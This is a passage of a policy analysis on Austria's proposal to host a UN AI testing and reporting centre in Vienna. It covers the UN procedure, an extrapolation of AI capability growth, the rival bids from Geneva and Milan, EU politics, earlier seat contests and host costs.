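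### From the concept to a vote

Austria wants to take its concept to the Global Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue cannot found an institution or spend money, and it ends with a non-binding summary of the discussion by the co-chairs. At most, Austria could gain a favourable mention in that summary and a list of governments willing to co-sponsor a resolution.

A subsidiary organ would then need several decisions in the General Assembly, whose next regular session opens in September 2027. A group of states would introduce a draft resolution, probably in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. If carrying out the resolution would cost the UN money, the Secretariat would have to estimate how much, and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, would examine the estimate. The Assembly normally adopts the next year's budget in late December, so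 a centre funded from the regular budget could not start before 2028.

The Fifth Committee is likely to be the hardest stage. Budget decisions formally need a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, but members usually look for consensus, which gives a large contributor many chances to delay. The main resolution might also divide the Assembly. The Russian text on AI governance passed the Second Committee this November with 79 votes in favour, fewer than half of the UN's members.

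By then, the Secretariat will be led by Guterres's successor, who takes office on 1 January 2027 and may not share his enthusiasm for the Call. A Secretary-General has no vote on a new body, but proposes the budget and can influence whether a host's offer is seen as timely or inconvenient. Austria would be wise to seek a meeting early in the year, before the new Secretary-General has settled on other priorities.

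Governments could also work through the G7 and G20, which Støre thinks can be more focused forums because the UN's field is so broad, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Britain plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise at Macron's meeting, Libnanews reports. At the same meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If the G20 agreed on shared test methods in the autumn of 2027, before the UN had voted on a Vienna centre, governments might see the centre as a duplicate, or as the obvious place for the G20's work if Austria had spoken to Britain in time.

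### How far AI could move in the meantime

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The best public models can complete tasks that would take a person about 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

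The IAEA's statute came into force 43 months after Eisenhower's speech, which is about twelve doublings at METR's rate. The table applies the same arithmetic to some shorter periods. All the figures in its last two columns are extrapolations from a recent trend, not forecasts by METR.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's offer to the Dialogue in New York | about 6 | 1.7 | 3 times |
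| Austria's offer to the end of 2027 | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| IRENA, from signing to entry into force | 17 | 4.7 | 26 times |
| IAEA, from speech to statute | 43 | 11.9 | about 4,000 times |

The last row can't be taken literally, because multiplying 27 hours by 4,000 gives about 108,000 hours, or more than 50 years of one person's work. No tester could set such a task and check the answer. The trend could slow if developers ran short of chips or electricity, and progress on software tasks may not carry over to other work. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. If progress were four times slower from now on, task length would still grow about eightfold in 43 months.

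The row for the end of 2027 is more useful, because it covers only the time Austria has given itself to write and present a concept. On this extrapolation, models that can now do about three days' work on their own would by then be able to do around ten weeks' work. A concept written in early 2027 that described dangerous abilities in detail could be out of date before the General Assembly voted on it. The founders would do better to settle the centre's procedures, such as who may request a test and who receives a warning, and let its staff revise the list of abilities several times a year.

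States could also shorten the wait for a treaty by agreeing to apply it provisionally from the day they sign it, which international law allows. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way in January 1948, and it governed most world trade for 47 years without formally entering into force.

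## Why Vienna rather than Geneva?

Governments could found the centre by any of these routes and still put it in another city. Vienna has a good case if the centre is to test models and handle confidential reports, but Geneva is better for writing standards or holding large meetings. Milan is the competitor that has come forward, though newspapers treat Geneva as the main rival. Milan's backers went public three months before Austria did.

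### What the two cities have

| Point | Vienna | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in the UN | One of four headquarters, and the only one in the EU | One of four headquarters |
| UN work on AI | Little so far | The ITU, and the first Global Dialogue |
| Technical bodies | IAEA and CTBTO | ITU, with the physics laboratory CERN nearby |
| Arms control | Some European arms control, through the OSCE | The Conference on Disarmament and the talks on autonomous weapons |
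| Host state's position | Neutral since 1955, in the EU since 1995 | Neutral since 1815, outside the EU |
| Host's latest term on the Security Council | 2027 and 2028 | 2023 and 2024 |

Even Krone, which reported the Austrian offer warmly, conceded that Geneva was ahead on AI. Part of that lead is temporary. Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue, which drew more than 3,000 participants from 163 countries, according to Kurir's *Austrija pokrenula inicijativu*, but the next one is in New York. The AI summit that Switzerland will host on 21 and 22 June 2027 also moves between countries. Swissinfo's *La Suisse accueillera le prochain sommet mondial sur l'IA* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, placed Geneva "at the epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the summit in New Delhi in February, and that the United Arab Emirates will be the host in 2028.

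The summit will be fairly modest. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at around CHF6 million and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, as the Swiss delegate in charge. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the government has dropped the usual session for heads of state and government to save money. But the Swiss want the summit to produce lasting partnerships and joint road maps. It opens seven weeks after the New York Dialogue, so Switzerland could present a firmer concept in June if the one Austria presents in May is vague.

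Geneva's permanent advantages matter more. The ITU is not going to move, and about 185 countries have missions in the city, more than in Vienna. A small island state with three diplomats in Geneva can send one to an AI meeting there, but it might have nobody in Vienna. A centre meant for the countries that earlier AI initiatives left out would need to pay for their delegates' travel or let them take part online.

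Vienna's best asset is the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, although they would be less useful than the Austrian government implies. The agency's inspectors have skills that would help an AI centre, such as negotiating access, keeping a state's secrets and writing findings that a hostile government cannot easily discredit. But they do not usually know how to test whether a language model can hack into a power station. Specialists who do are easier to hire in Switzerland, because Google has one of its largest engineering offices in Zurich and the country has two leading technical universities. Switzerland also has a public supercomputer in Lugano, called Alps, with more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

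Neither country can count on a steady supply of AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped their export to most of the world. It exempted 18 close partners, including Italy, but not Austria or Switzerland. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Whoever runs a testing laboratory in either city would still want a written assurance of supply from the US government.

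A civilian centre would do better to keep some distance from weapons negotiations. That is easier in Vienna than in Geneva, which hosts disarmament talks, so the talks are a weaker argument for Geneva than they seem.

Krone described Austria's coming term on the Security Council as Vienna's trump card. Austria beat Germany to the seat in June. The term covers the two years in which governments would have to consider the concept, and members take turns to preside for a month, so Austria will have at least one chance to put AI on the agenda, as France did in September. However, the Council has no say over where a new civilian body sits. Austria also needs the goodwill of Germany, which signed the Call, is a large UN donor and hosts the UN's offices in Bonn. Austria may find it harder to ask Germany for money after beating it in the election.

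### Milan's rival plan

On 27 July, the American Chamber of Commerce in Italy proposed Milan as the seat of a future UN body for the ethical governance of AI. Its managing director, Simone Crolla, reasoned that such a body would certainly have to be created, so "let's do it in Milan" (Adnkronos' *Ia, Milano candidata a sede Onu per la governance etica*). Two Italian business federations joined the effort, and on 9 November their committee presented the plan to Italian politicians.

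The Milan committee has been more specific than the Austrian government about the work. As Italpress' *Milano candidata come sede Onu per la governance etica dell'intelligenza artificiale* explains, the centre would have four jobs in its first year:

- keeping a public library of test methods whose results are comparable between countries;
- building ethics and fundamental rights into technical tests;
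- training evaluators and regulators from countries without an AI safety institute;
- giving technical support to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue when the UN asks for it.

It would make no rules, set no technical standards and receive no money from the UN's regular budget. Organisations that already handle incident reports would continue to do so. Much of this would also suit Vienna, and Austria could reduce its work by reading the Italian papers before writing its own.

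Milan is not yet formally Italy's candidate, which weakens its bid. According to Vaccara, in *Milano si candida come capitale dell'intelligenza artificiale, la risposta dell'Onu*, Alessio Butti, the Italian undersecretary for innovation, has promised the government's support, and the foundation that owns Milan's trade fair has offered to house the centre. But the committee was still asking the government to write to the new UN Secretary-General in January and to sign the Call, which Austria signed in September. A UN spokesman, Farhan Haq, said only that the organisation knew of the reports and would have to look more closely at the proposal.

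The two bids came into conflict in the European Parliament in November. Letizia Moratti, a former mayor of Milan, was the first signatory of a resolution that would have backed her city. The SPÖ (2026), the Social Democratic party in Austria's governing coalition, called it "highly strange" to favour a city before the UN had opened any selection. It urged the chancellor's party, which belongs to the same European group as Moratti, to stop her.

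The leaders of the Parliament's political groups then removed Milan from the text, and members rejected amendments from right-wing parties to put it back. The version that passed on 26 November welcomes a UN structure for AI somewhere in the EU. According to La Notizia's *Sede Onu per l'IA*, the text postpones the choice of seat until the General Assembly has settled the body's mandate, form and governance.

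The Parliament has no power over the seat, but its support would have given Milan an advantage over Vienna. Moratti told Il Giornale that she now wants a single European candidate and hopes it will be Milan. Austria may therefore have to win a contest inside the EU before it competes with Geneva.

### Does EU membership help or hurt?

The Austrian government presents Vienna's location as an advantage because it is the only UN headquarters in the EU. For a centre that would need access to American models to test them, being in the EU is more likely a mild handicap.

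In the November resolution, the Parliament argued that the EU was well placed to host UN bodies partly because of its "approach to ethical governance". This may be the argument least likely to persuade Washington. Two weeks earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, members had voted by 405 to 133 for a text that also asked for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. Neither vote is binding, but an American official who already suspects that technical dialogue will drift towards global governance could cite both as evidence.

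The legal risk for companies is smaller than the political one. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. A developer could therefore lend the centre an unreleased model without making it subject to the Act. The usual agreement between an international organisation and its host country would also prevent Austrian and European officials from accessing the centre's files.

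If the centre took on evaluations for the European Commission, American developers would see it as an arm of the regulator. The founders could reduce this problem by keeping such work separate from voluntary tests and promising companies never to share results between the two.

Some people think an EU seat need not offend Washington. In Cronaca Milano's *Milano sede di un nuovo pilastro ONU per la governance* (2026), the American Chamber argues that a centre without regulatory powers fits the principles that G20 innovation ministers, including China's, adopted by consensus at Chapel Hill on 2 September. Those principles favour light rules for each sector and reject new all-embracing regulators. The Chamber has an interest in saying this because it is promoting a bid, but the point also holds for Pröll's version of the Vienna centre. The EU has also been easing its regulation a little. In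 March the Parliament voted by 569 to 45 to postpone some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Mediafax's *Aplicațiile de tip nudifier, interzise*), though these rules mostly cover uses such as recruitment and lending rather than frontier models themselves.

Precedent supports Austria's case, because major powers accepted Vienna as the seat of a new organisation after Austria joined the EU in January 1995. The nuclear test ban treaty, finished in 1996, names Vienna as the seat of its organisation, and the United States, Russia and China all signed it. All three have also stayed in the Vienna-based IAEA. EU sanctions normally include an exception that lets a member state admit people to meetings of an organisation it hosts, so even a Russian official under a travel ban could come to Vienna. The comparison with 1996 is imperfect because the EU now wants other countries to copy its AI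 law, and it had no such law on nuclear tests then.

Switzerland would probably still be the more comfortable choice for the Americans. It is outside the EU, and in 2025 its government decided against a general AI law on the European model. It plans instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States has signed. Vindobona reports that Switzerland is considered the more trustworthy location, but does not say by whom. The Russian government disagrees. It stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss adopted EU sanctions in 2022, though Austria applies the same sanctions.

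### How governments chose earlier seats

The UN has no standing procedure for choosing a body's seat. The governments that set up the body decide, either by a vote or by naming the city in the treaty.

Vienna got the IAEA because it was acceptable to both sides in the Cold War. The four powers that had occupied Austria since 1945 left in 1955, and that October the Austrian parliament declared the country permanently neutral. Two years later the new agency's members chose the city for its headquarters.

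UNIDO, the UN's industrial agency, came to Vienna in 1967, and the government promised a proper headquarters. Bruno Kreisky, chancellor from 1970, believed that a small neutral country was safer with the UN in its capital. Austria built the Vienna International Centre between 1973 and 1979 for about 8.8 billion schillings (roughly €640 million). The federal government paid 65 per cent and the city of Vienna the rest. Austria then leased the complex to the UN organisations for 99 years at one schilling (seven euro cents) a year.

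Vienna lost two later contests. In 2009 it competed with Abu Dhabi and Bonn to host IRENA, the renewable energy agency. Abu Dhabi offered about $136 million and won after Germany and Austria withdrew before a vote. Bonn received a technology centre, and Vienna was promised a liaison office. In 2015 Vienna, Geneva and Port of Spain competed for the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Vienna dropped out in the first round of a secret ballot of member states, and Geneva narrowly beat Port of Spain in the second.

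Vienna thus lost once to a richer bidder and once to Geneva, where most of the diplomats working on the subject were already based. Geneva has a similar advantage on AI standards. Its advantage on testing is much smaller, because no UN body in either city tests frontier models.

Dividing the AI work between Geneva and Vienna could ease the rivalry. There is a precedent in the test ban treaty, which diplomats negotiated in Geneva but chose to monitor from Vienna. For AI, Geneva could host the standards work and most of the talks, while Vienna hosted a laboratory or reporting desk. Switzerland might accept that more readily than an Austrian bid to host all of it.

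Relations between the two hosts are already strained. UN agencies short of money are looking for cheaper cities than Geneva. In *Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva*, a Financial Times report published by Swissinfo, Swiss officials say about 20 countries, including Austria, are trying to profit from this, and one complains of "blatant poaching". A new centre would take nothing away from Geneva, and Austrian diplomats would do well to point this out early.

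### What a host gives and what it earns

A host state normally signs a headquarters agreement with the organisation. Under this agreement, the police may not enter the premises without permission, and courts may not seize the archives or order the organisation to hand over documents. Staff pay no national income tax on their salaries and have immunity for their official acts, and the most senior have diplomatic status. The organisation pays no direct taxes or customs duties on its official business. Since 2021 Austria has had a general law on these privileges, which new agreements can build on.

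An AI centre that collects incident reports would benefit more from the protection of its archives than from the tax exemption. Switzerland, Italy and most other hosts can offer the same protection, so it would not be a reason to choose Vienna over them.

Money and offices might. A current Swiss bid shows the going rate. Geneva and Kenya both want the secretariat of a new UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which is still working on its rules of procedure. Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to host new global anti-pollution body* lists what Switzerland would pay:

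- CHF500,000 a year towards the panel's work;
- CHF1 million once, to launch it;
- CHF50,000 a year for offices, at least until 2029;
- CHF10,000 once for each employee.

On the same terms, a reporting desk with 12 employees would cost Switzerland just under CHF3.9 million over five years. Austria could match that fairly easily, but it would find it harder to match a host that offered to build and equip a testing laboratory. In June the Swiss government also approved CHF269 million for Geneva as a diplomatic centre, some of it for the city's AI ambitions. Austria has so far not offered a building or a sum of money, although cuts at the UN may free some offices in the Vienna International Centre.

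Besides providing free rent, Austria shares the cost of major repairs to the Vienna International Centre with the organisations in it, and provides police protection and a large conference centre next door. In return, the organisations employ thousands of people who live and spend money in Vienna, and their meetings bring business to hotels. Estimates commissioned by Austrian governments have put the gain to the economy at more than €1 billion a year. Such estimates usually count everything the organisations and their staff spend, but give less weight to what those offices and workers might otherwise have produced.

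The Swiss foreign ministry estimates that international Geneva generates about CHF4 billion of economic activity a year. In Avvenire's *Milano e intelligenza artificiale, una candidatura che porta lavoro* (2026), which argues for Milan, Crolla credits international Geneva with almost 37,000 jobs, one in ten in the canton, and expects "hundreds" of skilled jobs for Milan. That many jobs would require a full laboratory. A desk with a dozen staff would make no visible difference to the economy of either city, and Austria would be paying mainly for influence and prestige.

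Swiss officials argue that moving to a cheaper city saves less than agencies expect, because somebody has to recreate the conference rooms, support services and diplomatic networks there. This is a reasonable warning to an agency considering leaving Geneva, but it applies less to a new body in Vienna, which already has all three.

### Reactions in Austria

Austrians have published little criticism of the centre. The sharpest came from the opposition Greens, who like the idea. In *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026), their digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, called Vienna a good place for international cooperation on AI, but said that while "a UN centre in Vienna would be nice", a working AI authority was a duty. The EU's AI Act had required Austria to set up supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, he said, and more than a year later it still had none. Citizens therefore did not know where to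 complain about a banned use of AI, and companies had nobody to ask, while the government was introducing AI systems in its own offices.

Zorba is right that this is embarrassing. Other governments will ask why a country that has not supervised AI at home wants to host the people who examine it for the world. The bid could still succeed, because the host does not run the organisation. The IAEA has stayed in Vienna even though Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on their only nuclear power station. But the government could remove the objection by setting up the authority before it presents its concept, and that would cost far less than a UN centre.

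The SPÖ defended Vienna against Milan, and Meinl-Reisinger of NEOS supported the offer from the start, so all three governing parties back it. Austrian AI researchers seem to have said little in public about the planned centre, and its best-known scientific supporter is still Hinton, who is not Austrian.

The centre has also had to compete for attention with the rest of Pröll's agenda. His November speech included 1,000 free AI workshops, primary schools without smartphones or laptops, and a new constitutional principle that technological progress must serve people. It is harder to interest newspapers in a UN body that may open in some later year than in those plans.

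Sebastian Kurz, the former ÖVP chancellor who now runs the AI company Dream, was in the audience. He praised Pröll's "clear vision" but warned that, with the United States and China leading, Europe "must not only write rules" but also innovate, Heute reported. He was talking about Europe in general and did not criticise the centre, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in the matter. Still, his remark points to a difficulty for the government, which is promising founders fewer rules while asking the world to trust Vienna with the oversight of AI.

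The plan has met little opposition in Austria, partly because it has no price yet. Austria has been under an EU excessive deficit procedure since 2025, and voters have objected to paying for the UN before. In 1982 about 1.36 million people, a quarter of the electorate, signed a petition against building a conference centre beside the UN buildings, but Chancellor Bruno Kreisky went ahead with it.
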